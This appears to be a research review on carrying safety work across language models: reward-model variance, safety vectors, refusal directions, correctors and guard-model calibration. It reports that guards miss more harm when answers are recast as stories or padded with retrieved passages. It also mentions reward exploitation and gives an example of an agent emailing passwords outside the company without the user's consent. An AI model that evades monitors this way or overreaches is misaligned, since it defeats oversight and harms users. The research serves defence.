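Best-of-4 sampling works equally well for both models because it needs only the order of the scores. Reinforcement learning uses how far each score is from the average. Model A's best answer is 0.40 above average and model B's is only 0.02 above, so the push towards the best answer is 20 times weaker for B. If all of B's answers had the same score, B would learn nothing from this prompt.

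*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that this is a general problem. The time training needs to raise the average reward by a given amount has a lower bound inversely proportional to the cube root of the variance. The variance for A is 400 times that for B, so the bound is about seven times higher for B. Since the variance depends on which answers a language model tends to write, the best reward model for one language model can make training another very slow. The paper also proves that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N sampling.

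To test this, Razin and colleagues used an existing reward model as the "true" reward. They made a copy that ranked all answers in the same order but with smaller gaps, and compared it with ordinary reward models that correctly ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the language model's own answers. The copy improved the language model more slowly than these less accurate models did. In the first few passes through the data, an ordinary reward model even worked better than the true reward. With longer training, though, the ordinary models stopped helping sooner, and the true reward could start to fall.

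Across these reward models, the early gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and 0.94 with the average of variance and accuracy. The exact values mean little because they come from only a handful of reward models, including the altered copy.

The researchers also trained several language models with four public reward models, and the best reward model differed between language models. One of the four gave the highest reward variance with every language model but was inaccurate. Training with it raised its own scores the most, without a matching gain in true reward. All of these results concern general preference.

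The same thing could happen with safety. A reward model may separate firm refusals from detailed instructions for a crime, yet give nearly equal scores to a new model's answers if they are all vague and slightly harmful. Its accuracy on a benchmark of clear cases wouldn't reveal the problem. A developer can check for it before training, with little compute, by scoring a few of the new model's answers to each prompt and measuring how much the scores vary.

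### Values from the base model

Low variance may partly explain why the Tulu model learned so little from the Llama-based reward models, but Malik and colleagues didn't measure variance in those runs. They found that reward models give slightly higher scores to text from their own base model or its close relatives.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that the preference extends to values. They gave ten leading reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had them score every word or word fragment in the vocabulary as a possible answer. Some of the same researchers had earlier studied two reward models that the same developer trained on the same comparisons. The one built on Google's Gemma gave its top scores to versions of "Love", and the one built on Llama gave its top scores to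 versions of "Freedom".

The pattern held across 54 versions of the questions. Llama-based reward models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", relatively high, while Gemma-based ones did the same for words about relationships, such as "friends". The base models showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave these words, before any training on instructions.

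Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from both bases, with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed in the first third of training but then persisted. With a different dataset, removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons. Reward models built on a third base, Qwen, still differed from those built on the other two after 100,000 comparisons.

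These results concern values in one-word answers and don't show that either family judges harm badly, but they complicate the advice to reuse the recipe. A reward model retrained from the new policy's own base trains that policy better, but it probably also shares the policy's leanings and so may be less likely to correct them. A reward model from another family could be a more independent check for choosing among finished answers, where a shared base seems to matter less.

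### Scoring one step at a time

Some reward models score each step of a solution as well as the finished answer. *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual way to label the steps without human help. A language model completes the solution from a given step many times (16 in this paper), and the step's score is the share of completions that reach the correct final answer.

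This makes the label a critic's estimate of what happens if one particular model continues from that step. After the same correct step, a strong model might finish correctly in 12 of 16 attempts and a weak one in 4, so the step would score 0.75 or 0.25 depending on which model produced the label.

Zhang and colleagues replace the simple share p with a formula that gives more weight to successes:

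$$r=\frac{1}{\eta}\log\big(1-p+p\,e^{\eta}\big)$$

With η = 10, one of the values used, the two scores become 0.97 and 0.86, so the choice of model matters much less. As η grows, the score approaches 1 for any step from which some continuations succeed. It then resembles the safety value function, which depends only on whether failure is still avoidable. When these reward models chose among finished solutions, accuracy was about 1 point higher than with earlier step-by-step methods on school mathematics and 2 to 3 points higher on competition problems. These gains don't show that the reward models transfer better between policies.

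*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested transfer more directly, using seven step-by-step reward models to guide two language models, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, through mathematics problems. In a guided search, the language model proposes several next steps, the reward model keeps the best, and the process repeats.

The search worked poorly for both language models when it used any of three reward models. For Llama, it did worse with these than a majority vote among complete answers, which needs no reward model. With the two strongest reward models, built on Qwen2.5-Math, more computation brought clear gains for both language models. On a harder set of competition problems, the gains were moderate with every reward model.

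Liu and colleagues attribute the failures to reward models scoring solutions unlike those in their training data. One of the three gave high scores to short, incorrect solutions, and the solutions in its training data were fairly short. This mismatch can't be the whole explanation, since the successful reward models were also trained on data from other language models.

Two of the failed reward models were built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and still guided that model badly, while the ones built on Qwen guided it well. For choosing among answers or steps, a reward model's quality seems to matter more than which model family it comes from.

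The weaker reward models did less damage in best-of-N sampling, where they scored only complete solutions. In a search, a scoring error at an early step removes every solution that would have followed from the rejected steps. These results all concern correctness. A developer who wanted to steer an agent away from harm step by step would probably face the same problem, and harm is harder to label automatically than a wrong answer.

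### A judge that stayed accurate

The best recent case of successful reuse comes from Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, who tested a judge built by their own company, FuturixAI. The judge receives a mathematics problem and an answer, and outputs the probability p that the final answer is correct. A small correction then makes the probabilities more realistic:

$$r=\sigma\big(a\,\mathrm{logit}(p)+b\big)$$

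The logit is the inverse of the logistic function σ. Agnihotri and Kapoor chose a and b using 1,024 answers from four other language models. With these values, a raw probability of 0.80 became 0.71. They then froze the judge and used its output as the reward for training Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model whose answers they had not used to choose a and b.

Across all 25,600 answers that the small model wrote during training, the average gap between the judge's stated probability and the actual share of correct answers was 0.074. The gap was 0.141 for a comparison judge that used the same base model but took its probabilities from ordinary next-token predictions. The average reward stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the true accuracy throughout training. It would have risen above the true accuracy if the small model had learned to exploit the judge.

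The small model also improved, although the judge never had access to the correct answers. The model's accuracy on 500 competition problems rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% after training on the real answers and 72.8% after training on random rewards.

Part of the reason may be that whether a final answer is correct doesn't depend on which policy produced it or what that policy would do next. In this respect, the judge is more like a cost function than a critic. The same judge was also better at finding the first wrong step in a solution than a reward model trained for that task, with a score of 0.77 against 0.72. Calibrated probabilities would be useful for safety too, because a safety limit needs a fixed reference point and a calibrated probability means the same thing for every prompt.

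The test was easy in some ways. The judge and the small model are both Qwen models, the judge is about 15 times larger, and training was a single run of only 100 steps. The subject was mathematics, where answers are clearly right or wrong.

The judge did worse when the researchers trained only on 1,758 problems that the small model mostly failed. It gave answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were. Training on the real answers has a different weakness. The small model failed all eight of its first attempts on 823 of these problems, so an exact answer key would score every attempt zero. This is the zero-variance case from Razin and colleagues, in which a perfectly accurate reward gives the model nothing to learn from. Adding the judge's estimate of how far each failed attempt got before its first error raised the final accuracy from 75.3% to 75.7%, which is too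 small to count as an improvement.

The correction fitted on mathematics also reduced the judge's errors in four other areas, but the judge remained overconfident about code. Only 74% of the programs it originally gave a probability above 0.9 were correct. Refitting a and b on 100 labelled programs cut the average gap from 0.142 to 0.090.

Collecting a hundred labels takes little work when about half the answers are wrong. Harmful answers are usually much rarer, so a developer who wants to recalibrate a judge of harm for a new model has the same problem as with V0's records, and first has to find prompts that make the new model give harmful answers.

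## Can safety training be copied between models as weights or activations?

A developer who has no suitable reward model, or no budget for another round of safety training, might instead copy the effect of safety training that someone has already done. The need usually arises after fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished language model on a narrower task, such as answering medical questions. Fine-tuning often makes a model more willing to answer harmful requests, even if the new data are harmless. Companies may fine-tune a model again whenever they collect new data, so they may have to repair its safety many times.

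If safety training changes a model's weights in much the same way each time, a developer could store that change once and add it to every later version. The stored change becomes part of the policy, unlike a critic or reward model, which evaluates the policy from outside.

### Adding a safety vector

Researchers call the stored change a safety vector. It is the difference between the weights of a safety-trained model and those of a less safe version of the same model. The developer multiplies it by a strength α and adds it to the weights of the target model:

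$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{target}} + \alpha\,\big(\theta_{\text{safer}} - \theta_{\text{less safe}}\big)$$

A simplified model with only two weights shows what can go wrong. Suppose the safer model has weights (5, 4) and the less safe version has (3, 3), so the safety vector is (2, 1). A developer fine-tunes the safer model on medical questions, and its weights become (2, 9). Adding the whole safety vector to these new weights gives (4, 10).

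Whether this repairs the model depends on why the first weight fell from 5 to 2. If the medical task needed a drop of only 1 and the rest was accidental damage to safety, the vector has undone exactly that damage. If the task needed the whole drop, the vector has undone two thirds of what the model learned in that weight. Subtracting one model from another can't distinguish these cases, because it shows how much each weight changed but not why. The vector has also moved the second weight 1 beyond where the medical training left it.

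RESTA (Bhardwaj et al., 2024) adds the safety vector with little adjustment. Later methods change the vector's strength or remove part of it to avoid the collision.

### Fitting the vector to its target

Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026), in *SafeGene*, adjust the strength of the transfer separately in each layer. They start with a safety-trained model and a less safe copy, and train a small add-on for every layer of the copy until the copy responds to harmful prompts as the safer model does. Each add-on is the product of two thin matrices, so it takes little storage. They keep only the add-ons in layers that respond more strongly to harmful prompts than to ordinary ones. For each new target model, the developer uses a few harmful prompts with safe answers to learn one number per remaining layer, which sets the strength of that layer's add-on. Each number starts at 1, and the training objective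 penalizes large changes.

The SafeGene experiments used five models from the Qwen, GLM and Llama families, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, each fine-tuned for four tasks, such as sorting news articles and answering yes/no questions. On average, the original models gave harmful answers to 32.2% of harmful prompts. Fine-tuning raised this to 39.9%, and SafeGene lowered it to 28.4%. Average task accuracy was 90.1% both before and after applying SafeGene, but the average after includes an unexplained gain of 5.9 points for one model on the news task. In the other 19 combinations of model and task, accuracy fell by only about a quarter of a point on average.

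In a further test, about nine tenths of the improvement came from the stored add-ons without any fitting. On one benchmark, the fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers 49.6% of the time. Using the add-ons with all the layer strengths left at 1 lowered the rate to 36.0%, and fitting the strengths lowered it further to 34.6%. The same add-ons worked for all four tasks, but each of the five original models needed its own set.

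The improvement was much smaller for Llama-3-8B, from 40.2% to 35.8%. The absolute rates also depend heavily on the judge. The main judge, a guard model, marked about 43% of the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B's answers as harmful, while a second judge marked only 80 out of a sample of 2,400, or about 3%. With SafeGene, the second judge's count fell to 11. The improvement appears under both judges, but neither figure reliably estimates how often the model would cause harm in use.

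Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ENCHTABLE*, set the strength by a formula instead. They first compute the safety vector under a linear approximation of the network, in which the effects of separate weight changes simply add up. This is meant to leave less in the vector that has nothing to do with safety. The strength in layer i is then

$$\alpha_i = \beta\,\frac{\lVert\Delta_{\text{task}}\rVert}{\lVert\Delta_{\text{safe}}\rVert}\,e^{-s_i}$$

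where Δ_task is everything the target has learned since pre-training and Δ_safe is the safety vector. The score s_i is high if the main directions of the two overlap in that layer, so the correction is weakest where a collision is most likely. With the default β of 0.1, the whole correction is at most a tenth as long as the task update. In the two-weight example, counting the move from (5, 4) to (2, 9) as the task update, the method would add at most about (0.5, 0.3) instead of (2, 1).

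The developer needs the pre-trained model that the target came from and a safety-trained model with the target's architecture, but not the target's training data. Wu and colleagues applied one safety vector to three specialised Llama 3 models they had downloaded, and computed new vectors for a Qwen and a Mistral model. The table gives results for the version that changes only the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens.

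| Target model | Unsafe answers: before | With RESTA | With EnchTable | Task score: before | With RESTA | With EnchTable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, code | 80.2% | 2.0% | 2.9% | 67.4 | 61.6 | 63.2 |
| Llama 3, mathematics | 47.1% | 4.2% | 0.9% | 59.7 | 44.3 | 57.8 |
| Llama 3, medicine | 8.3% | 23.3% | 0.3% | 73.7 | 61.7 | 70.1 |
| Qwen2.5, code | 32.4% | 5.6% | 5.4% | 68.3 | 66.2 | 72.6 |
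| Mistral, code tasks | 64.8% | 64.5% | 15.0% | 40.6 | 40.6 | 43.6 |

RESTA worked well on the code models built on Llama and Qwen, had almost no effect on the Mistral model, and made the medical model nearly three times as likely to give an unsafe answer, so a stored correction that helps one model can evidently make a closely related one less safe. EnchTable improved safety in every reported case. A version of EnchTable that changes the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, also kept the mathematics and medical scores within 0.1 points of the originals.

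Both parts of the method, the linear approximation and the scaling formula, seem necessary. On the Llama code model, the linearised vector without the scaling formula left the unsafe rate at 80.6%, probably because the unscaled vector was too small to matter. The formula without the linear approximation lowered the rate only to 63.7%, and the task score fell to 57.7. Strengthening the correction by raising β reduced the unsafe rate until β reached about 0.12, after which the rate rose again. The task score fell throughout.

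Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *LSSF*, remove part of the safety vector before adding it. They run the safety-trained model on 128 harmful questions with refusals as answers, and find the directions in which each layer's output varies most. They then keep only the part of the vector that lies in those directions:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{target}} + \alpha\,P\,\big(\theta_{\text{safer}} - \theta_{\text{less safe}}\big)$$

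Here P is a projection, a matrix that leaves the chosen directions unchanged and removes everything perpendicular to them. The full method also emphasizes the strongest directions. If only the first weight in the earlier example matters for refusals, P turns (2, 1) into (2, 0), and the repaired model has weights (4, 9). The second weight no longer changes, but the possible collision in the first weight remains.

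The tests used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, fine-tuned on news articles, questions from Yahoo Answers and Chinese medical conversations. The training data also contained some harmful examples, so the models had largely stopped refusing harmful requests. After fine-tuning on the Yahoo questions, the Llama model refused 4%, 49% and 12% of three sets of harmful prompts. After repair with LSSF, it refused at least 99% of each set, and its accuracy on the Yahoo task was 64%, compared with 63% before the repair. RESTA reduced accuracy to 25%. On the medical task, a score for similarity to doctors' answers fell from 0.44 to 0.42 with LSSF and to 0.18 with RESTA.

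Another experiment tested the discarded part of the vector more directly. Zhou and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass safety training. Its refusal rate on one set of harmful prompts rose from 87% to 98%, but its scores fell from 68 to 20 on difficult reasoning problems and from 82 to 35 on following instructions. They then added only the projected part of the change from this training to the original model. The refusal rate rose by the same amount, and both scores stayed at their original levels.

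Zhou and colleagues conclude that safety occupies a small set of directions isolated from the model's general abilities. Their experiments show that much of the damage a safety vector does to those abilities is avoidable. Their formal argument for isolation is weaker, because they assume that the part of the vector that suppresses general abilities has no effect on safety.

All these methods add one list of weights to another, position by position, so the source and target must have compatible architectures. Matching architectures are probably not enough, because the same weight can serve different purposes in two models trained separately from scratch. In these experiments, the source and target came from the same family. This is a stricter limit than the one on reward models, which work best for training related models but can still be used to choose among other models' answers. Wang and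 colleagues also tested only single text answers, and they leave tool use and longer conversations for further study.

### Directions taken from another model

A correction can also come from a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. In *Turning the Spell Around* (Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues, 2025), the researchers gave a model 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts, averaged the activations for each group, and subtracted one average from the other:

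$$s = \bar{h}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmless}}$$

Pushing activations in this direction makes a model more likely to refuse. The researchers build the push permanently into the weights. They replace each matrix W that writes to the model's running state with

$$W' = W + \alpha\,\hat{s}\,\bar{w}^{\top}$$

where ŝ is the direction scaled to length 1 and w̄ is the average row of W. For a typical input, the new term adds a small amount of ŝ to the layer's output.

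A direction contains one number for each activation in a layer, so it fits only models whose layers have the same width. Qwen2.5 14B and Qwen2.5 32B meet this condition, and Abu Shairah and colleagues used each model's direction in the other. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded on four benchmarks.

| Benchmark | 14B model: original | Own direction | Direction from 32B | 32B model: original | Own direction | Direction from 14B |
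|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | 32.3 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 42.0 | 21.7 | 28.7 |
| HarmBench | 7.2 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 18.4 | 12.2 | 12.5 |
| WildGuardTest | 12.1 | 5.1 | 4.3 | 14.8 | 10.4 | 11.9 |
| WildJailbreak | 81.2 | 43.9 | 34.5 | 83.3 | 72.6 | 76.9 |

The borrowed direction helped in every case. In both models, the 32B model's direction worked at least as well as the 14B model's, which suggests that a direction's quality depends partly on its source. Abu Shairah and colleagues think the larger model may represent safety more distinctly. On six tests of knowledge and reasoning, no score fell by more than 2.1 points with a borrowed direction. The exchange included no random direction for comparison and involved only one pair of models, both from the same family.

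Adding a direction works better before fine-tuning than after it. Llama 2 7B originally refused 99.8% of harmful requests, but only 82.7% after fine-tuning on general instructions. Adding the direction after fine-tuning raised the refusal rate only to 85.5%, while adding it before fine-tuning kept the rate at 98.6%.

The source model must also separate harmful prompts from harmless ones when the direction is measured. The researchers tested four "uncensored" models, which their developers had trained not to refuse. A direction computed while the model had written instructions to refuse harmful requests raised refusals by 22 to 36 percentage points. A direction computed without those instructions lowered refusals in three of the four models. This is a reason to take the direction from a related model whose safety training is intact.

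If two models have different widths, a developer first has to translate the direction. Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, do this using the models' vocabularies. A language model has a vector for each token and chooses the next token by comparing its final activations with these vectors. Related models tend to arrange the vectors in similar ways. Lee and colleagues took 100,000 tokens that the two models share and found the matrix A that best converts the source's vectors u_S into the target's vectors u_T:

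$$A = \arg\min_{A'} \sum_{\text{tokens}} \lVert A'u_S - u_T\rVert^2$$

They then multiplied the source's direction by A and added the result to the target's activations. This can also work in earlier layers, because each layer adds its output to a running total, so some of the change remains when the model chooses a token.

In one study, directions from the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3 usually changed the 8B version's choices in much the same way as its own directions did. The behaviours tested included refusal, flattery and willingness to accept correction. The study also transferred directions for toxic language between GPT-2 models of four sizes. Subtracting a transferred direction usually reduced toxicity about as much as subtracting the model's own.

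The Llama tests measured how likely the model was to pick one of two prepared answers, not how it behaved in free text. In one example from the refusal test, the question is whether there is a God, and the "refusing" answer is that the model has no personal beliefs. A direction that changes this choice won't necessarily stop a model from helping with a crime. The translation also depends on a shared vocabulary and similarly arranged vectors. Lee and colleagues found low similarity among the Gemma 2 models, so the method may not work even within the same model family.

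### Evidence that safety and general learning share directions

*Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah et al., 2025) found no directions specific to safety in the weights of five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. If such directions existed, a developer could transfer or protect them without affecting anything else in the model.

The researchers compared the weights of each original model with those of its safety-trained version, and ranked the directions in this difference by how much the weights had changed along them. Some tests used general alignment training, which also teaches a model to be helpful, and others used training on safe answers alone. The researchers then trained the safer models on mathematics problems or on harmful answers, and kept only the part of each new weight change that lay in the top-ranked directions. If these directions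 were specific to safety, they should matter more for the harmful training than for the mathematics.

The top directions mattered for both mathematics performance and harmfulness. Qwen2.5 1.5B solved 47% of a set of mathematics problems before the new training and 61% after it. With only the part of the change in the top quarter of directions, it solved 53%, compared with 50% for a random quarter. Harmful training raised its harmfulness score from 1.55 to 2.09 on a scale from 1 to 5. The top quarter alone raised the score to 1.80, and a random quarter raised it to about 1.65. Any change in the top directions seems to have a large effect, whether good or bad.

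The symmetry was less exact in some larger models. In Llama 2 7B, the top quarter gave almost the same mathematics score as a random quarter (24% against 23%) but a clearly higher harmfulness score (2.34 against 1.91). The top directions may therefore be somewhat more important for safety than for mathematics in that model, though its mathematics score could not vary much.

Ponkshe and colleagues next tried using the directions as a filter. They trained models on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers, then removed the part of the change that lay in the top directions. The models became less harmful but also worse at mathematics. Removing random directions reduced harmfulness at about the same rate, with less loss of mathematical ability.

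They also measured how far the main directions of different changes overlap. If Q₁ and Q₂ contain k₁ and k₂ perpendicular directions of length 1, the overlap is

$$\frac{\lVert Q_1^{\top}Q_2\rVert_F^2}{\min(k_1,k_2)}$$

The overlap is 0 if the two sets of directions are perpendicular and 1 if one contains the other. Alignment and harmful training never had the largest overlap, even though they push the same behaviour in opposite ways. The largest overlap was between the mathematics and harmful changes with general alignment training, and between the mathematics and safety changes with training on safe answers alone. The results were similar in every layer and with a different method of safety training.

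In a final comparison, activations on two collections of harmful prompts didn't consistently overlap more with each other than with activations on mathematics prompts.

### Why a correction can still help

This last result is consistent with the successful use of a single direction. If harmful and harmless prompts each produce activations with 100 main directions and share 99 of them, the overlap is 0.99, but the remaining direction may still separate the two groups well. A method that pushes activations along one direction needs only that one, though it can still have side effects. In the smallest model that Abu Shairah and colleagues tested, refusals of harmful requests rose from 90.4% to 99.3%, but compliance with harmless ones fell from 98.6% to 91.4%.

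The results for weights are more direct evidence against methods that filter a task's own update, such as SafeLoRA, which projects the update onto supposed safety directions. In tests by Wu and colleagues, SafeLoRA reduced the mathematics model's score from 59.7 to 3.0, and unsafe answers rose from 47.1% to 57.6%. In tests by Wang and colleagues on classification tasks, however, it preserved accuracy and modestly reduced harmful answers. Filtering therefore doesn't always fail, but it can remove much of what the model has learned.

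SafeGene, EnchTable and LSSF keep the task's update and add something to it. A small addition can reduce harmful answers with little harm to the task, even if it uses the same directions as the task. Fine-tuning brings a model close to its lowest error on the task, where a small shift of size ε raises that error roughly in proportion to ε². Fine-tuning didn't minimise harmful answers, so the same shift can reduce those in proportion to ε. In suitable units, a shift of 0.1 then raises task error by 0.01 and reduces harmful answers by 0.1, while a shift of 1 changes both by 1. This explanation is an inference, but it fits the small corrections that work in EnchTable and the large drops in task performance that often follow when RESTA adds the safety vector almost whole.

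Ponkshe and colleagues therefore cast more doubt on Zhou and colleagues' explanation of LSSF than on LSSF's results. They don't test LSSF's directions, which come from activations on harmful questions rather than from changes in weights. They also suggest that powerful directions could still help control a model if developers constrain their use.

If safety and task learning share directions, a developer can't assume that a correction with no side effects on one model will have none on the next. The RESTA results for the medical model show that a correction that makes one model safer can even make another less safe. Each target model needs its own tests on harmful requests, on its task, and on harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, such as a nurse asking about a dangerous dose. If the side effects are unacceptable, the developer can leave the weights unchanged and have a separate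 model correct the finished text.

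## Can one separate model check and correct many others?

A model that works only on text can process the output of any language model, including one available only as an online service. It might be a corrector, which rewrites answers, or a guard model, which classifies them as safe or unsafe. Unlike a safety vector, neither has to match the architecture of the model whose answers it processes. But developers train both on answers from particular models, and a new model may write differently.

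### Correcting finished answers

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Aligner*, trained a corrector on examples that each contain a question x, an original answer y_o and an improved answer y_c. Training minimises

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log \mu_{\phi}(y_c \mid y_o, x)\big]$$

where μ_φ is the probability that the corrector, with weights φ, writes the improved answer when it receives the question and the original. Without y_o, this would be ordinary training on good answers. With y_o, the corrector can copy whatever is already right and only has to learn what to change. The researchers encouraged this by first training it to copy answers unchanged.

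Several open models wrote the original answers to about 27,000 questions. GPT-4, Llama2-70B-Chat and human annotators then revised them according to written principles, leaving good answers unchanged. The researchers trained correctors with about 2, 7 and 13 billion parameters and used each one to correct answers from 11 models without further training. Three of these models, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, were available only online, and the other eight were open models from the Llama 2, Vicuna, Alpaca and Beaver families.

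On two sets of safety-related questions, the 7B corrector improved harmlessness by 23.8% and helpfulness by 21.9% on average. The 68.9% helpfulness improvement in the paper's abstract matches the average for two sets of everyday dialogues. All these percentages compare corrected answers with the originals, so they don't measure how many harmful answers remained.

Harmlessness improved for all 11 models, on both sets of questions and with every size of corrector. The gains were largest for Alpaca-7B (47% and 71% with the 7B corrector), which had no safety training, and smallest for Llama2-70B-Chat (2% and 4%), which had a lot.

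Eight of the 11 models had contributed to the corrector's training data, which makes this a weaker test of reuse. Six had written original answers, and GPT-4 and Llama2-70B-Chat had written corrections. For the other three, GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and Beaver-7B, the average gain in harmlessness was about 18%. The corrector therefore seems to work on models that did not contribute to its training data, though perhaps a little less well.

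A corrector can also make good answers worse. On one of the two safety sets, the 7B corrector reduced the helpfulness of three models by 1.0% to 6.6%. The 2B and 13B correctors caused no such losses, so choosing a larger corrector doesn't necessarily avoid them. The average can also improve even when many individual answers get worse.

### Correcting one sentence at a time

If a model makes a mistake in the second line of a calculation, the rest of its answer may be useless, and a corrector that receives the finished text has to redo the work itself. Lou, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Stream Aligner*, let the corrector step in earlier. The main model writes one sentence, the corrector copies or rewrites it, and the main model continues from the corrected text. The training objective becomes

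$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log \mu_{\phi}(s_c \mid s_o, x, p)\big]$$

where s_o is the original sentence, s_c is the corrected one and p is the corrected answer so far.

The corrector needs less knowledge because the main model writes most of what follows each correction. In mathematics, an 8B corrector improved the accuracy of Llama3-70B-Instruct by 3.5%, and a 70B corrector improved it by only 3.6% after 15 rounds. A 2B corrector improved Llama2-70B-chat's answers by up to 41.2% in helpfulness and 36.0% in harmlessness. These are the best results over different numbers of rounds. GPT-4 judged the answers and had also written some of the training corrections, so it may have favoured the corrector's style.

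More correction was not always better. After a certain number of rounds, harmlessness kept rising but helpfulness fell, because the answers became too wordy.

Correcting sentence by sentence also makes the result depend more on the main model's policy. Aligner produces the final text, so the main model cannot undo its corrections. With Stream Aligner, the main model writes the next sentence after each correction, and a correction that improves what one model writes next may not do so for another. The main models in these results had all supplied sentences for the training data, so the experiments provide little evidence of how well the corrector would work with an unfamiliar model.

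### Guard models and the answers they judge

A guard model is usually a language model that has been fine-tuned to answer with a word such as "safe" or "unsafe". The probability it gives that word serves as its confidence. Operators can use this to block clear cases automatically and send doubtful ones to a person, but only if the confidence is realistic. Researchers measure this with the expected calibration error. They sort verdicts into groups b by confidence and compute

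$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}(b) - \text{confidence}(b)\big|$$

where n_b of the N verdicts are in group b. If a guard is 95% confident in every verdict but right only 75% of the time, its error is 20 points.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine guards on 12 datasets. Even the best had an average error of 11.4 points when judging answers. They also grouped answers to jailbreak prompts by the model that wrote them. The table shows the range of F1 scores across ten such models for four of the guards. F1 combines the share of harmful answers that a guard catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and 100 is perfect.

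| Guard | Source of its training answers | F1 | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard | Llama models | 44.4–74.6 | 10.5–49.4 |
| Aegis-Guard-Defensive | Mistral | 31.2–89.3 | 22.2–40.8 |
| HarmBench-Mistral | Several models | 80.0–100 | 3.0–30.1 |
| WildGuard | Several models | 80.0–94.5 | 9.2–37.3 |

Training on answers from several models seems to make a guard's accuracy more stable, but its confidence still varies widely. A threshold that works for one model's answers may therefore be wrong for another's.

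Some of the variation in F1 probably comes from how often each model gives harmful answers, not from its writing style. Eight of the nine guards had their lowest F1 on answers from Llama 2, including Llama-Guard, which was trained on Llama answers. If Llama 2 refused more often than the others, fewer of its answers were harmful, and that alone would lower F1. Suppose a guard catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. Its F1 is 92 if half the answers are harmful, but only 63 if 5% are, because more than half of the answers it flags are then harmless. An operator who moves a guard to a safer model should expect a lower F1 for the same reason.

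The question can also affect how a guard model judges the answer. Liu and colleagues replaced answers with a blank space, which is harmless whatever the question. Three versions of Llama-Guard gave "safe" an average probability of about 63% when the question was harmless, but only 16% to 29% when it was harmful.

Harmless background text has a similar effect. Many assistants retrieve documents and add them to the user's question. She, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, collected about 54,000 answers from eight models and had five guards judge each answer twice, once with the question alone and once with Wikipedia passages added to the question. The verdict changed in 8.4% of cases on average, although the answer was the same. The researchers checked 150 of these changes by hand, and 64% replaced a correct verdict with a wrong one. A single passage was enough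 to cause most of the changes.

A safety judge's accuracy also depends on the style of the answers it checks. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) found that rewriting answers as stories raised three judges' miss rates for harmful answers by 12 to 24 percentage points, while human judgements barely changed. A fourth judge, Llama Guard, became more cautious. A guard may therefore do worse on a new model simply because that model has a more literary style.

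Thresholds are hard to set for some newer guards. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a guard that reasons before giving its verdict and puts 99.8% of its scores at zero or one. Operators usually accept few false alarms, and when these were limited to 1%, the guard kept only about a tenth of its ability to catch harm. A guard that gave only a label had a calibration error of 4.3 points, so its threshold was easier to adjust.

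### From answers to agents' records

The same harm can appear as a request, an answer or a command in the middle of an agent's task. *UniGuard* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tested guards on forms of input they had not been trained on. The table gives F1 scores on records of agents using tools and on two benchmarks in which the guard must apply a rule supplied with the case.

| Guard | Agent records (ATBench) | Supplied rules (PolicyGuardBench) | Supplied rules (DynaBench) |
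|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 7.3 | 59.5 | 13.2 |
| AgentDoG-4B, built for agent records | 71.1 | 60.6 | 65.9 |
| PolicyGuard-4B, built for supplied rules | 7.1 | 87.6 | 72.0 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B | 9.8 | 4.3 | 56.7 |
| UniGuard-0.6B | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 |

Every public guard they tested had a calibration error above 30 points on at least one of these benchmarks.

UniGuard is the small Qwen guard in the table with further training. Pham and colleagues took 1,000 safety cases and presented each in several forms, such as a question, a conversation and an agent's record. They trained the guard to represent different forms of the same case similarly, and penalised it for being more confident about one form than its accuracy on the others justified. Its calibration error on agent records fell from 49.2 to 7.9 points, and its performance on ordinary questions and answers hardly changed.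 However, the specialised guards were still better at their own tasks, and Pham and colleagues don't claim that UniGuard can handle new kinds of harm or new tools.

### Separating the rule from the guard

Sending a password by email may be normal in one company and forbidden in another. If a guard learns a single standard during training, its developer has to retrain it for each company. If the guard instead receives the rule in writing when it makes a judgement, an organisation can change the rule without changing the guard, much as a designer can change a cost function without changing the dynamics.

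In *RePolicy*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a guard that also chooses which rules apply. Its library contains 30 documents, each with a short description of its scope and a detailed list of requirements. The researchers call these documents policies, but they are written rules for judging an agent, which the agent doesn't use to choose actions. The guard receives the complete record of an agent's work and the short descriptions. It selects up to five documents, receives their full text, and then gives a reason and a verdict.

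In one example, a user asks an agent to help a colleague get access to a test database. The agent opens a file of passwords and emails them to an outside address without asking the user. The guard selects the document on external messages, which requires the user's explicit confirmation before passwords leave the organisation. The guard then marks the record as unsafe. A company with different requirements could edit that document.

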